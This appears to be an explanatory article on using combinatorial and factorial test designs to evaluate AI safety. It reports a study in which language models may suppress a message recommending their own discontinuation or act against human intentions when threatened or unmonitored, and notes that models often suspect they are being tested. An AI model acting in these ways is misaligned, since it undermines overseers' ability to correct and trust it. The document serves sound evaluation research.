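# Combinatorial coverage of deployment situations in AI safety testing

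## Why AI behaviour is tested in combinations of conditions

Combinatorial testing is a method for choosing a small set of tests when a system's behaviour depends on many conditions. Software engineers developed it for programs that run on many platforms or accept many inputs. Researchers now apply it to AI systems, whose users, instructions, tools and stored information vary between uses. The method is needed because some failures appear only when particular conditions coincide. In most of the software researchers have examined, only a few conditions had to coincide to cause a failure, which makes the method practical.

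In one example, an AI agent manages bank accounts under a rule that lets every authorised person use every listed account. One update to the agent's instructions adds Bob to the authorised people, and a separate update to its memory adds a new account to the list. Bob can use the new account only when both updates are in place, so a tester who checks each update on its own will approve both. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution*, use this case to illustrate a kind of failure that they also found in experiments with language-model agents.

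### Factors, levels and interaction order

A *deployment situation* is the full set of conditions under which someone uses an AI system on one occasion. A tester cannot vary every condition, so they choose some. Each chosen condition is a *factor*, and each value it can take is a *level*. In the bank example, the factors are whether the instructions authorise Bob and whether the memory holds the account, and each has the levels "no" and "yes". A *configuration* is one choice of level for every factor, so the example has four configurations, one of which fails.

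The terms "factor" and "level" come from statistics. Software testers often write "parameter" and "value" instead, but the textbook chapter *Test Generation from Combinatorial Designs* keeps the statistical terms and treats a program's inputs as factors.

A *failure-inducing combination* is a minimal set of factor levels that together make the system fail, and its *interaction order* is the number of factors in it. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, by Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, gives the example of a microwave oven whose controller fails when the power is on "High" and the time is 20 minutes. The order is two because the failure occurs whatever the oven's other settings are.

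### Why testing one factor at a time is not enough

The obvious way to keep the number of tests small is to start from a normal configuration and change one factor at a time, resetting it before changing the next. With k factors of v levels each, this takes 1 + k(v − 1) tests, so twelve two-level factors need only 13.

The plan works if each factor's effect does not depend on the others. It cannot reveal the failure involving Bob's access, because that failure needs two changes and each test changes at most one factor from the starting point. The twelve factors form 66 pairs, and none of the 13 tests changes both factors in any pair.

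*Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010), a tutorial for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), shows how ordinary program code produces the same pattern. Its example program contains a faulty instruction that runs only if pressure is below 10 and, inside that branch, volume is above 300. The program never reaches that instruction if only the pressure is low or only the volume is high.

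Testing every configuration would find all such failures, but k factors with v levels each have vᵏ configurations. Twelve two-level factors have 2¹² = 4,096 configurations, and twelve three-level factors have 531,441. Each additional two-level factor doubles the total. In *An Investigation of the Applicability of Design of Experiments to Software Testing*, Kuhn and Reilly (2002) give the example of a device with 20 inputs of ten settings each, which has 10²⁰ configurations. The few hundred tests that a typical development budget allows would cover a fraction smaller than 10⁻¹⁵ of them.

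### The smallest covering array

A *covering array of strength t* is a set of configurations in which, for any t factors, every combination of their levels appears at least once. Each row is one test and each column is one factor.

Suppose the tester of the bank agent adds a third factor, whether a human reviews the agent's actions before they take effect. Three two-level factors have eight configurations. These four contain every pair of levels:

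| Test | Bob authorised | Account in memory | Human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | no | no |
| 2 | no | yes | yes |
| 3 | yes | no | yes |
| 4 | yes | yes | no |

Coverage can be checked one pair of columns at a time. In tests 1 to 4, authorisation and account take the values no-no, no-yes, yes-no and yes-yes. Authorisation and review take no-no, no-yes, yes-yes and yes-no, while account and review take no-no, yes-yes, no-yes and yes-no. Each pair therefore has all four combinations exactly once. Three tests would be too few, because any two factors have four combinations and each test covers only one of them.

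Changing one factor at a time would also take four tests here, one with every factor at "no" and three that each change one factor to "yes". These tests cover nine of the twelve pairs. They miss the three pairs in which both factors are at "yes", including the pair that gives Bob the account, so they would not find the failure that the covering array finds in test 4.

A covering array of strength two can miss a failure that depends on three conditions, as the same example shows. If a human reviewer would notice and block Bob, the failure occurs only when Bob is authorised, the account is present and there is no review. Test 4 happens to have that configuration. But the four configurations left out of the table also form a covering array of strength two, and in that array Bob and the account appear together only under review. A tester who had picked those four would have covered every pair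 and still passed an agent that fails when the reviewer is absent.

### What the array guarantees

If every failure is caused by a combination of at most t of the chosen factors, a covering array of strength t includes every such combination in at least one row. If every row passes, no configuration of those factors fails, including the thousands that nobody ran. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo call this testing "pseudoexhaustive" rather than exhaustive because testers usually have to group a large range of values into a few levels.

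Kuhn and Reilly concede that nobody can know in advance how many conditions must be combined to expose every fault in a system. They suggest relying instead on the record of past failures in similar systems. If no known failure of that type of software needed more than a certain number of conditions, testers can cover combinations up to that size. For high assurance, they require that faults be triggered by combinations of only a few conditions, and that testers be able to list the relevant values from the specification and build tests for them. They also expect the method to work poorly for software that depends on sequences of events, which is a serious limitation for testing agents that act over many steps.

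The choice of factors also affects what a given strength guarantees. *M$^3$-Test* (2026), a study of systems that answer questions about pictures, gives a case in which the tester alters both the image and the text. If each alteration is one of four types at one of three intensities, a tester who treats "image alteration" and "text alteration" as two factors has twelve levels in each and must run all 144 configurations to cover every pair. Splitting type from intensity gives four factors, and 16 tests then cover every pair. Both suites have strength two, but the smaller one doesn't guarantee that every type and intensity of image alteration is tested with every type and intensity of text alteration, because each such combination now involves four factors.

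*TestifAI* (2026), a paper on testing deep-learning systems, raises another objection. It says that covering arrays spread tests widely without modelling how the conditions interact, so they give no prediction for combinations larger than those they were built to cover. This is true of the array itself, which is only a list of tests. A tester who wants a prediction has to add a statistical model or an argument from past failures.

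### Why the arrays stay small

Covering arrays reduce the number of tests needed because each test covers many combinations at once. The 20-input device has ten settings per input, which makes 19,000 pairs of settings to cover. Each test covers 190 of them, one for every pair of inputs, and Kuhn and Reilly cite a method that covers them all in 180 tests. At least 100 tests are necessary, because any two inputs have 100 pairs of settings between them and each test covers only one of those.

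The NIST tutorial gives two smaller examples. An application that must run on three operating systems, two browsers, two network protocols, two processors and three databases has 3 · 2 · 2 · 2 · 3 = 72 possible platforms, and ten of them cover every pair of options. A word processor with ten on-off text effects has 1,024 configurations, and 13 tests cover every on-off combination of any three effects, if we ignore that a few effects, such as subscript and superscript, can't be used together.

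According to the tutorial by Kuhn and colleagues, the number of tests generally grows in proportion to vᵗ log k, where k is the number of factors, v is the number of levels per factor, and t is the number of factors whose combinations are covered together. Because growth in k is only logarithmic, going from 20 factors to 40 adds a modest number of tests. Raising t by one multiplies the leading term by v, so with ten-level factors, moving from pairs to triples takes roughly ten times as many tests. The number of tests needed therefore depends more on how many conditions interact to cause real failures than on how many conditions a deployment situation contains.

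### Where the method came from

Design of experiments is the branch of statistics concerned with choosing which conditions to vary together so that a few trials yield as much information as possible. In the 1940s the statistician C. R. Rao introduced *orthogonal arrays* for this purpose. An orthogonal array is a covering array in which every combination of levels of any t factors appears the same number of times. The four-row table above is also an orthogonal array. Because the combinations appear equally often, an experimenter can estimate each factor's effect independently. The review *Orthogonal Arrays* (2025) lists agricultural, medical and industrial experiments among the uses.

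Mandl (1985), in *Orthogonal Latin Squares*, applied such designs to compiler testing. One of his tests checked whether compilers for the language Ada compared letters in an order the programmer had defined rather than alphabetically. The test varied four factors with four levels each: the left-hand letter, the right-hand letter, the comparison operator, and whether each letter was written directly in the code or stored in a variable. Of the 256 possible configurations, he ran 16, chosen so that every pair of levels from different factors occurred exactly once.

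Mandl claimed that the 16 tests gave about as much useful information as the 256. He reasoned that a compiler fault might well be tied to one operator or one form of expression, but probably not to one operator with one particular pair of letters. This is plausible for a compiler, though the 16 tests could not confirm it. The need for exact balance also forced him to leave out the operators for equality and inequality. Including them would have made six operators, and no suitable square exists for factors with six levels.

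Covering arrays require each combination of parameter values under test to appear at least once, whereas orthogonal arrays require each to appear equally often. *Covering arrays on graphs* explains that orthogonal arrays cannot be built for many numbers of parameters, and that the looser requirement still produces good tests. Statisticians use equal counts to estimate effects, but software testers who only want to see whether anything breaks have little need of them. By 1997, Cohen, Dalal and colleagues had a tool, described in *The AETG System*, that generated tests covering all valid pairs, triples or larger combinations of a system's configuration settings, user inputs and external events.

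Early users of combinatorial testing mostly tested only pairs of conditions, because larger arrays took too long to compute. In 1999, NIST began investigating how many conditions must combine to cause real failures. In data from a handful of systems, its researchers found no failure that needed more than six, which made larger arrays worth computing. NIST's *Combinatorial testing*, a page on the field's founding papers, lists a 2007 algorithm that builds arrays covering combinations of any size while excluding forbidden ones, and a 2013 paper on measuring which combinations an existing set of tests or data contains. By 2008, NIST and the University of Texas at Arlington were giving away tools for this kind of testing, according to Kuhn, Lei and Kacker's *Practical Combinatorial Testing*.

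Combinatorial testing of AI predates the current work on machine learning. Kuhn and Reilly describe pairwise tests of the Remote Agent, an expert system that planned operations aboard NASA's Deep Space 1 probe without human intervention. More recently, NIST and Virginia Tech held the first workshop for their joint project, *Combinatorial Testing for AI-Enabled Systems*, in September 2024. The project's standard example is the self-driving car, which can encounter any combination of light, rain, fog, animals and road markings. One main aim is to measure whether the test environment contains the combinations that the car will encounter on the road. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) notes that researchers have recently used combinatorial testing to assess large language models.

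### How a language model differs from the software the method was made for

In a covering array, a combination counts as tested once it has appeared in one test. That is reasonable for a compiler, which normally gives the same result each time it processes the same program. A language model usually draws its output partly at random, so it may behave well in one run of a configuration and badly in the next. A single pass is therefore weak evidence that the model behaves well in that configuration. Some faults in conventional software are also intermittent, but in language models this variation is normal.

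The inputs are also free text. Mandl could take his levels from the definition of Ada, and the maker of a microwave oven can divide cooking times into ranges. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo state the assumption behind such ranges, which is that if the system works for one value in a group, it works for the others. A request to transfer money has no comparable scale. A user can word it politely or angrily, write it in Welsh, or put it in the middle of a long email, and the model may respond differently to each version. The tester has to turn every configuration into a *rendering*, the specific prompt, files and tools that implement it. Each configuration has many renderings, so a row of the array can pass in one wording and fail in another.

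Testers also need a way to decide whether an output is acceptable, which they call an *oracle*. In the NIST tutorial, Kuhn and colleagues consider this the most glaring difficulty in all software testing, since a thousand generated inputs are of little use to someone who does not know what the program should do with them. Their remedies include watching for crashes, placing checks inside the code, and computing the expected result from a mathematical model of the system. Mandl could judge results easily because the definition of Ada settles whether one letter comes before another. For a language model, correct behaviour is often not written down anywhere, and a harmful answer can look as orderly as a good one. Whether Bob's access to the account is a failure depends on what the account's owner wanted, which neither update includes.

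## Describing deployment situations as factors and levels

A covering array combines only the conditions the tester puts into its columns. Before building one, the tester writes an *input model*, which consists of the factors, the levels of each factor, and the combinations of levels that cannot occur. Writing the model mostly takes judgement, and the finished array does not show whether that judgement was poor.

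### Collecting candidate factors

Records of real use show how people phrase their requests and what they leave out. *STELLAR* (Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for testing applications built on language models, which the researchers tried on in-car assistants that recommend places to drivers. They reviewed conversations with real users and asked experts at BMW how drivers phrase their requests. From these sources they derived style factors, such as politeness, slang, and whether the driver names the kind of place or only hints at it.

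In *Green Shielding*, Li, Sanchez and colleagues (2026) study how the wording of a medical question changes the diagnoses a language model suggests. They began with exam questions, which contain all the necessary information and have one right answer, then moved to questions written by patients, which are often vague and incomplete. A tester who worked only from exam questions might never think to include completeness as a factor.

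Factors also come from product specifications. The database behind one of the BMW team's assistants records each venue's type, price, cuisine, rating, parking and payment options, and the team used all six as factors.

Incident reports are a useful source of factors because they describe the conditions present when something went wrong. A report on the bank agent from the previous section would include both updates that led to Bob's access, and so supply both factors.

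A threat model starts from a possible harm and works back to the conditions that would make it more likely. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong and colleagues, 2026) divides the failures of AI agents into 16 kinds, such as drifting from the original task. For each kind, the paper lists the boundary the agent must respect, the tools the agent could misuse and the pressure a user might apply. Jia and colleagues use these headings to write individual scenarios, but another tester could turn them into factors.

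### The twelve factors of the UK study

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, combined theory with the results of earlier experiments. In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) studied which features of a situation make language models more likely to act against human intentions. In one of their simulated workplaces, an assistant picks out important messages for a chief executive and can suppress one that recommends discontinuing the assistant.

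Six of their factors come from the *instrumental convergence thesis*, which holds that intelligent agents with very different goals would tend to adopt some of the same strategies, such as avoiding shutdown. The other six are conditions on which the thesis makes no prediction. The researchers revised both the factors and their levels during the project before settling on these:

| Factor | Levels | What varies |
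|---|---|---|
| Goal instruction | 2 | Whether the system prompt, the AI's standing instructions, gives it a goal |
| Goal conflict | 2 | Whether the AI's goal clashes with what the humans want |
| Action oversight | 2 | Whether a human appears to review the AI's actions |
| Action efficacy | 2 | Whether the unsanctioned action would achieve its purpose |
| Filler richness | 2 | How much irrelevant material surrounds the task |
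| Threat to the AI | 3 | Replacement, another threat, or none |
| Anti-misalignment instruction | 5 | From encouragement to be creative to a detailed ban on deception and sabotage |
| Independence instruction | 5 | From strong independence to compulsory consultation |
| Reasoning instruction | 6 | How the AI should think before acting, if the prompt mentions it |
| Reasoning privacy | 8 | What the prompt claims about who can see the AI's written reasoning |
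| Date | 8 | Every third month from July 2024 to April 2026 |
| Reasoning tag | 8 | The name of the marker that the AI should put around its reasoning |

The number of configurations is the product of the numbers of levels:

2⁵ · 3 · 5² · 6 · 8³ = 32 · 3 · 25 · 6 · 512 = 7,372,800.

This is 1,800 times the 4,096 configurations of twelve two-level factors. Much of the difference comes from the three eight-level factors, which alone multiply the total by 512. The institute collected 628,653 samples across 23 language models and 11 environments. Even if it had used them all on one model in one environment and never repeated a configuration, it would have covered less than 9% of the total.

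### Choosing the levels

Some factors have natural levels, such as whether a reading light is on or off. Others are continuous, such as a microwave's cooking time, and the tester has to divide them into ranges. Sorokin and colleagues use four restaurant ratings between 3.5 and 5. Järviniemi and colleagues use two levels for the amount of irrelevant material, "minimal" and "full", which in their spam-filter environment means 8 or 16 emails.

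The best places to divide a factor's range into levels are where the correct behaviour changes. If the bank agent needs a second approval for transfers above £10,000, a tester should include amounts just below, at and just above the limit. With levels called only "small" and "large", the agent could pass the tests for both and still mishandle a transfer of £10,001.

Instructions have no numerical scale, but a tester can often put them in order. The independence factor, for example, ranges from instructing the AI to solve problems "without requiring human handholding" to instructing it to defer to humans in difficult situations. A neutral level in between serves as a baseline for both ends.

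The one factor that Jia and colleagues vary in every scenario has no neutral level. In one version, the agent reads that it is "trusted to operate independently" within normal scope. In the other, it reads that actions outside normal operations are "rare and strictly prohibited" and that it must pay attention to safety risks. Agents behaved unsafely less often under the second wording for most kinds of risk. Without a neutral version, we can't tell how much of the difference came from the warning making agents safer and how much from the expression of trust making them less safe.

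### Ruling out impossible combinations

Sorokin and colleagues use a rule that deletes the cuisine from any request for car repair, because a driver looking for a repair shop does not ask for Italian food. Similar rules, agreed with BMW's experts, delete price and cuisine from requests for hospitals or museums.

These rules belong in the input model because a tester who finds an impossible combination later has to repair the array. A row that combines "car repair" with "Italian" cannot run as written. Dropping the row also removes its other combinations, some of which may appear in no other row. If the tester states the rule first, an algorithm can place those combinations in rows that will run, and nobody will count the impossible pair as a gap in coverage.

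The tester risks ruling out a combination that is unusual but possible. Sorokin and colleagues give the example of a constraint against requests that are both polite and very directive. But a driver might well say "Please take me to the nearest hospital now", and the assistant should handle it correctly. For their tests with harmful questions, they imposed no constraints because they saw no clear conflicts they could exclude without introducing bias.

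In the UK study, it is debatable whether the company's documents can conflict with the AI's goal when the system prompt gives it none. Järviniemi and colleagues still varied the two factors independently, which kept this combination in the tests and let them estimate each factor's effect separately.

A single constraint can greatly shrink the model. Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications*, extend the earlier work to an assistant that operates 18 car settings. Thirteen settings have two values each, the temperature runs from 16 to 26 degrees, and four seat heaters have four values each. With temperature counted in whole degrees, there are 2¹³ · 11 · 4⁴ = 23,068,672 complete car states. To keep requests short and realistic, the researchers limit each one to at most three components. If a component means one of the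 18 settings, this leaves only 20,435 different requests.

### Turning configurations into tests

Järviniemi and colleagues wrote templates with blank fields to render their configurations. A program fills in the fields with the wording for some levels, while other levels add messages or documents to the simulated workplace. They show oversight, for example, by having a user ask the AI to email her when it has finished so that she can check the emails it has sent.

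Sorokin and colleagues have a language model write the request instead. For navigation, they give it the chosen levels, a limit of 12 words and ten example requests. From the levels "bar", "Italian", "rating 4", "polite" and "no perturbation", it produced "Could you find me please an Italian bar, rated 4".

Templates give the tester exact control over what changes between two tests, but they repeat the same sentences, so a result may hold only for that wording. A language model produces more natural variety but sometimes fails to express the levels it was given. Two experts reviewed 50 of the generated navigation requests and judged 93.5% valid on average. The rate for car control was 96%.

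A validity rate of 93.5% means that about one test in fifteen is faulty. This matters more in a covering array than in a random sample, because an array may contain a combination only once. If the rendering of that one row leaves out the Italian food, the combination remains untested even though it appears in the array. The tester should check every rendering and replace the faulty ones. One way to check a rendering is to show it to someone who has not seen the configuration and ask which levels the test contains.

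Järviniemi and colleagues reviewed their environments by hand and with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. They expect that some errors remain, but they read enough transcripts to think it unlikely that a major one affected a large share of the tests.

Even a correct rendering can fail if the AI under test does not read or understand it. In one of the institute's environments, the AI had to review transcripts for signs of cheating, and many models did not open all of them, which explains much of the high rate of apparent misconduct there. The researchers also don't know whether models understood the action-efficacy factor as intended, because they conveyed it through subtle hints, whereas they often described a threat or a conflict of goals in several paragraphs. The small effect of action efficacy could therefore mean that models behave much the same whether or not their actions would work,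 or that they missed the hints.

### The STELLAR models

The two papers by the BMW team give these sizes for their input models:

| Application | Factors | Configurations |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful questions | 8 | 5,600 |
| Navigation | 13 | 11,664,000 |
| Car control | 18 | 1.87 billion |

All three models mainly describe the request. They combine its content and style with deliberate distortions, such as missing words, filler like "hm", and words replaced by homophones, as speech recognition might do. The UK factors mainly describe the circumstances in which the AI works. Although the navigation model and the UK model are similar in size, full coverage of one would give almost no evidence about the other. The BMW team chose factors that suited its purpose, and a search over combinations of those factors found more failures than random or combinatorial tests in most set-ups.

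The published numbers are hard to reconstruct. For harmful questions, the table of factors has ten entries rather than eight. One of them is the category of harm, which the researchers say has 13 levels, but 5,600 is not divisible by 13. For car control, 1.87 billion is 81 times the number of car states calculated above. That would fit four more factors with three levels each, perhaps the four style factors, which are not included in the count of 18. The exact levels are in the software released with the papers, and anyone interpreting a coverage figure for these applications would need them.

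### Having a language model write the input model

Language models can also draft the factors and levels. Engineers who have tried this with ordinary software report that, in common testing scenarios, a language model easily supplies the factors and values for a basic input model. Asking it for more use cases helps them notice possible interactions and work out the constraints. This makes the method easier for people who know little about the product.

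Such a draft is a reasonable starting point, but a language model is most likely to suggest conditions that people have often written about. It may miss conditions specific to one company's tools and customers, which usage records and incident reports would reveal. If the system under test is also a language model, the two may share blind spots.

Jia and colleagues cover 16 kinds of failure. For each kind, experts wrote seven complete scenarios, and a language model used these to generate 100 more. A second language model scored the candidates and a set of rules removed unsuitable ones, leaving 60. Experts inspected a sample of these. This gave 67 scenarios for each kind of failure, or 1,072 in total. The selection rules spread the scenarios over different domains and tools, but they do not guarantee that any particular domain and tool appear together in a scenario.

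### How an input model goes wrong

Researchers can detect a missing factor when the listed factors fail to explain the results. For a few pairs of model and environment, Järviniemi and colleagues ran a random selection of configurations 30 times each to estimate how often the AI misbehaved in each one. They then tried to predict these rates with statistical models. In many cases, a statistical model that used only the twelve factors did much worse than one that also used the AI's particular goal and the details specific to each environment. Even the fuller model explained, on average, only about half of the explainable variation.

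Part of that shortfall may come from interactions between factors, which neither statistical model included. In one case, though, the researchers suspect that the missing factor was which transcripts the AI had to review. These were selected using a random number, and the selection seems to have had a large effect on the AI's behaviour.

Some environment-specific details also had a large effect. Rephrasing the user's instructions made almost no difference, but writing a security alert in a theatrical style did. A tester who varied only the twelve factors and kept every alert in one style would have missed this.

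Levels can also be too coarse to separate safe situations from unsafe ones. In the UK study, the level "goal present" covers eight different goals, including advancing American interests, putting safety first and accelerating progress. If an AI behaved well with seven of them and badly with the eighth, the results for "goal present" would be mixed for no visible reason. Researchers can find the cause by recording the specific goal in every test, as the institute did, and splitting the results by goal afterwards. When the institute's researchers did this, models from the same family resembled one another more than models from different families, but the researchers found the pattern otherwise hard to interpret.

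Factors that a tester cannot vary independently leave gaps in the plan. The institute's 11 environments come from six underlying scenarios, and in seven of the 72 combinations of factor and scenario, the factor could not be varied or was left fixed. The spam-filter scenario, for instance, has neither goal conflict nor threat as a factor. Each gap divides the number of configurations in its scenario by two or three, so 23,040,000 of 44,236,800 configurations remain across the six scenarios. The researchers had difficulty designing scenarios in which all twelve factors made sense, and they consider this the main obstacle to adding more.

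A rendering may change more than the tester intended. To show that an unsanctioned action would not work, one of the institute's environments mentions that another person is independently reviewing the same transcripts. This also suggests that someone would notice the AI's mistakes, which is close to the separate factor of oversight. If the AI then behaves better, either factor could be responsible. The tester can check for this by rendering the level another way, such as by making the action futile for a reason that involves no reviewer, and seeing whether the effect remains.

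Li and colleagues face a similar difficulty. They rewrote patients' questions in neutral medical language to remove the patient's manner of writing while keeping the clinical content. After the rewriting, language models suggested shorter and more plausible lists of diagnoses but missed more of the likely and dangerous conditions. This is evidence about wording only if the clinical content survived, because a dropped symptom could by itself explain why a model missed a dangerous condition. The rewriting also removes several features at once, so we cannot tell which of them mattered.

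Finally, an AI may recognise that it is being tested, which adds a condition that deployment lacks. Järviniemi and colleagues searched the written reasoning of several models for signs of this. Claude Opus 4.5 believed or suspected that it was in a test in 30% of transcripts, ranging from 2% to 69% depending on the environment. Some factors also changed these rates. A conflict of goals, for example, made suspicion more likely in the Claude 4.5 models, so suspicion could explain part of the conflict's apparent effect on behaviour. The researchers found no strong evidence on how much suspicion alters behaviour. Their method also detects suspicion only if the AI writes it down, and they could not read the full reasoning of many models.

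### Why coverage depends on the factors chosen

A coverage figure is a share of the combinations in an input model, so it changes when the model changes, even if the tests stay the same. Consider four tests that vary only the goal in the system prompt and whether a human reviews the AI's actions:

| Test | Goal | Human review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | no |
| 2 | none | yes |
| 3 | ethical | no |
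| 4 | safety | yes |

If the goal factor has the levels "absent" and "present", as in the UK study, there are four pairs of levels. The tests contain all four, so two-way coverage is 100%. If each of the eight goals is a separate level, the factor has nine levels, including "absent", and there are 18 pairs. The same tests contain four of these, so two-way coverage is 22%.

If the AI misbehaves only when its goal is acceleration and nobody reviews its actions, all four tests pass. The suite looks complete under the first model, but under the second the tester can see that 14 pairs are missing, including the dangerous one.

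The finer model requires more testing. Giving the goal instruction nine levels raises the UK study's total to 33,177,600 configurations. It also raises the minimum number of tests that can cover every pair from 64 to 72, because the two largest factors then have nine and eight levels instead of eight each. A tester under pressure could instead improve the coverage figure without running new tests, by merging levels or deleting a factor.

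Random sampling has the same problem because, as Järviniemi and colleagues point out, even a uniform choice among levels depends on which levels the tester has written down. Of their eight levels of reasoning privacy, five specify that humans cannot see the AI's reasoning, two specify that they can, and one leaves this unspecified. A uniform choice would therefore make the reasoning private in 62.5% of tests. If the tester merged the five private levels into one and the two visible levels into another, the share would fall to a third.

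## Running a factorial experiment on model behaviour

In a *factorial experiment*, a tester runs some of an input model's configurations, varying several factors together, to measure how each factor changes the failure rate. A statistical model fitted to the results can predict the failure rate of configurations that nobody has run, which a covering array alone does not do.

### Choosing which configurations to run

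A *full factorial* design contains every configuration. Three two-level factors need eight tests, but the UK study's twelve factors would need 7,372,800 for each AI model in each environment.

A *fractional factorial* design contains a selected share of the configurations. Under the definition in *Fractional Factorial Designs* (Rocke, 2025), four two-level factors in eight runs make a half fraction, because the full design has 16 runs. Five two-level factors in eight runs make a quarter fraction.

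The selected runs must vary the factors independently. Rocke gives a chemical example in which every run at 250 degrees has 1% catalyst and every run at 200 degrees has 1.5%. A difference in yield could come from the temperature or the catalyst, and more runs of the same kind would not show which. An AI tester makes the same mistake if every prompt that threatens the AI with replacement also leaves out human oversight.

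A tester can also draw each factor's level at random, independently of the others. Over many tests, this spreads the levels of each factor across the levels of all the others. This method works with any number of levels, and the tester can stop at any time. But some imbalance will remain by chance, and rare combinations may never be tested.

Järviniemi and colleagues sampled at random but with unequal probabilities. For example, they included a goal conflict in 75% of tests, because they expected more misbehaviour there, and made the unsanctioned action ineffective in only 15%. An 85/15 split measures a factor's effect about as precisely as an even split of half as many tests, so they gave up some precision to observe more misbehaviour.

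### What a half fraction confuses

The four tests of the bank agent in the first section are a half fraction of eight possible configurations. Suppose that the agent fails whenever Bob is authorised and the new account is in memory, and that human review makes no difference. The full design then gives these results, with the original four tests as half A:

| Half | Bob authorised | Account in memory | Human review | Result |
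|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | no | no | no | pass |
| A | no | yes | yes | pass |
| A | yes | no | yes | pass |
| A | yes | yes | no | fail |
| B | no | no | yes | pass |
| B | no | yes | no | pass |
| B | yes | no | no | pass |
| B | yes | yes | yes | fail |

A tester who runs only half A sees one failure in the two tests without review and none in the two tests with it, so review seems to cut the failure rate from 50% to zero. In half B, review seems to raise the rate from zero to 50%. All eight tests together show the true failure rate, which is 25% with or without review.

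If we write "yes" as +1 and "no" as −1, the review column is always the product of the other two columns in half B, and minus that product in half A. The four tests in either half therefore cannot separate the effect of review from the joint effect of Bob and the account. Statisticians call this *aliasing* or confounding.

NIST's *Confounding (also called aliasing)*, a page of its statistics handbook, explains the pattern in half B. If c₃ is the effect of the third factor and c₁₂ is the interaction of the other two, a tester who tries to calculate c₃ gets c₃ + c₁₂. In half A the result is c₃ − c₁₂. The other two main effects are mixed with two-factor interactions in the same way.

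People who use such designs assume that interactions are small compared with the main effects, which NIST calls the "sparsity of effects" assumption. This assumption is false in the bank example, and safety testers are often looking for failures caused by interactions like that one.

Designs with more runs separate effects better. In a typical quarter fraction of six factors, which has 16 runs, the main effects are mixed only with three-factor interactions, though some two-factor interactions are still mixed with each other. A tester who becomes interested in an interaction after running a half fraction can follow NIST's advice and run the other half.

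### The logistic model

Each test of an AI's behaviour ends in a pass or a failure, so the quantity to predict is a probability, p. A model that simply added up effects could predict probabilities below zero or above one. Statisticians avoid this by working with the odds, p/(1 − p), and taking their logarithm, which can be any number. The model that Järviniemi and colleagues fitted is

log(p/(1 − p)) = b + c₁(F₁) + c₂(F₂) + … + c₁₂(F₁₂).

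Here b is a baseline and cᵢ(Fᵢ) is the amount that the chosen level of factor i adds to the log-odds. Adding 0.69 doubles the odds. The model is *additive*, since the amount for one factor does not depend on the levels of the others. To allow for interactions, the tester adds a term for every pair of factors:

log(p/(1 − p)) = b + Σ cᵢ(Fᵢ) + Σ dᵢⱼ(Fᵢ, Fⱼ).

A factor with v levels needs v − 1 terms, because one level serves as the point of comparison. The twelve factors therefore need 5 · 1 + 2 + 2 · 4 + 5 + 3 · 7 = 41 terms. The interaction between two factors needs the product of their term counts, so two eight-level factors need 7 · 7 = 49. All 66 pairs together need 734 terms, and three-factor interactions would add another 7,552.

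With the baseline included, a tester has to estimate 42 numbers for the additive model and 776 for the model with pairs. Fitting either model takes at least as many different configurations as there are numbers to estimate, and in practice far more tests, because a single pass or failure carries little information.

### Percentage points and log-odds

Whether two factors interact can depend on the scale. Take these invented failure rates:

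| | Goals agree | Goals conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Human review | 4% | 20% |
| No review | 20% | 60% |

A goal conflict adds 16 percentage points under review and 40 without it, so the factors interact strongly when measured in percentage points. The odds rise from 1:24 to 6:24 under review and from 6:24 to 36:24 without it. A goal conflict therefore multiplies the odds by six in both cases, so the additive logistic model fits perfectly and the interaction term is zero.

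Two factors can also interact in odds but not in percentage points. If the last rate were 36%, a conflict would add 16 percentage points in both rows, but it would multiply the odds by 6 under review and by only 2.25 without it. Anyone reporting that two factors "interact" or "do not interact" therefore has to name the scale.

Järviniemi and colleagues prefer log-odds to percentage points because a rise from 1% to 5% is a much larger relative change than a rise from 50% to 54%, though both are four percentage points. That is a good reason to use log-odds when studying what influences an AI, but someone deciding whether to deploy it also needs percentage points, since both rises mean four more failures per hundred uses.

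The choice of scale matters for combinations because an additive logistic model can fit even the bank agent's failure. Suppose the log-odds of failure are −15 with neither update and each update adds 10. The failure rate is then below one in a million with neither update, 0.7% with one, and 99.3% with both. The updates do not interact in log-odds, yet a tester who tries each one alone will almost never see the failure. Finding no interaction in log-odds therefore does not justify going back to testing one factor at a time.

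When a factor raises a rate in one condition and lowers it in another, no rescaling that keeps the rates in order can remove the interaction. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026) gives an example from a two-by-two experiment on two of Google's Gemini models. The researchers made the system prompt and the user's prompt each either neutral or security-oriented, and measured recall, the share of the cases a system ought to catch that it does catch. Under the neutral system prompt, a security-oriented user prompt raised Gemini 3 Flash's recall from 52.8% to 67.4%. Under the security-oriented system prompt, it lowered recall from 98.5% to 85.7%. The interaction is the difference between these two changes, −12.8 − 14.6 = −27.4 percentage points. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, it was −30.7 points.

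The experiment also shows how a main effect can mislead. Averaged over both system prompts, the user prompt's effect on Gemini 3 Flash is only +0.9 points. The paper compares this with +32.0 points for the system prompt and reports a ratio of about 35.6. The system prompt did matter more, but the ratio is this large because the user prompt's effect was a large rise under one system prompt and a large fall under the other, which nearly cancel when averaged.

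### Why interactions need more data

Suppose a tester splits 1,600 tests evenly over the four cells of a two-by-two table and the failure rate is around 20% in every cell. They estimate a main effect by comparing 800 tests with the other 800, which gives a standard error (the typical size of the chance error) of about 2 percentage points. They estimate the interaction by comparing one difference with another, and because each of the four rates rests on only 400 tests, the standard error rises to about 4 points.

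Halving a standard error takes four times as many tests, so the tester would need 6,400 tests to measure the interaction as precisely as the main effect. If the interaction is also half as large as the main effect, measuring it with the same relative precision takes 16 times as many tests.

Factors with many levels make this worse. The UK institute ran an average of about 2,500 tests for each pair of AI model and environment. In 5% of tests, the researchers told the AI that it must consult humans, and in an independent 5% they told it that its reasoning was visible and monitored. The two levels should therefore coincide in about six of the 2,500 tests, too few to estimate their joint effect unless it is very large.

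The experiment yields even less information when failures are rare. GPT-5 misbehaved in only one of the 11 environments, and Claude Opus 4.5 in two. In each model's other environments, the observed rate of misbehaviour was zero at every level of every factor, so those tests provide almost no evidence about which factors matter.

### The UK institute's experiment

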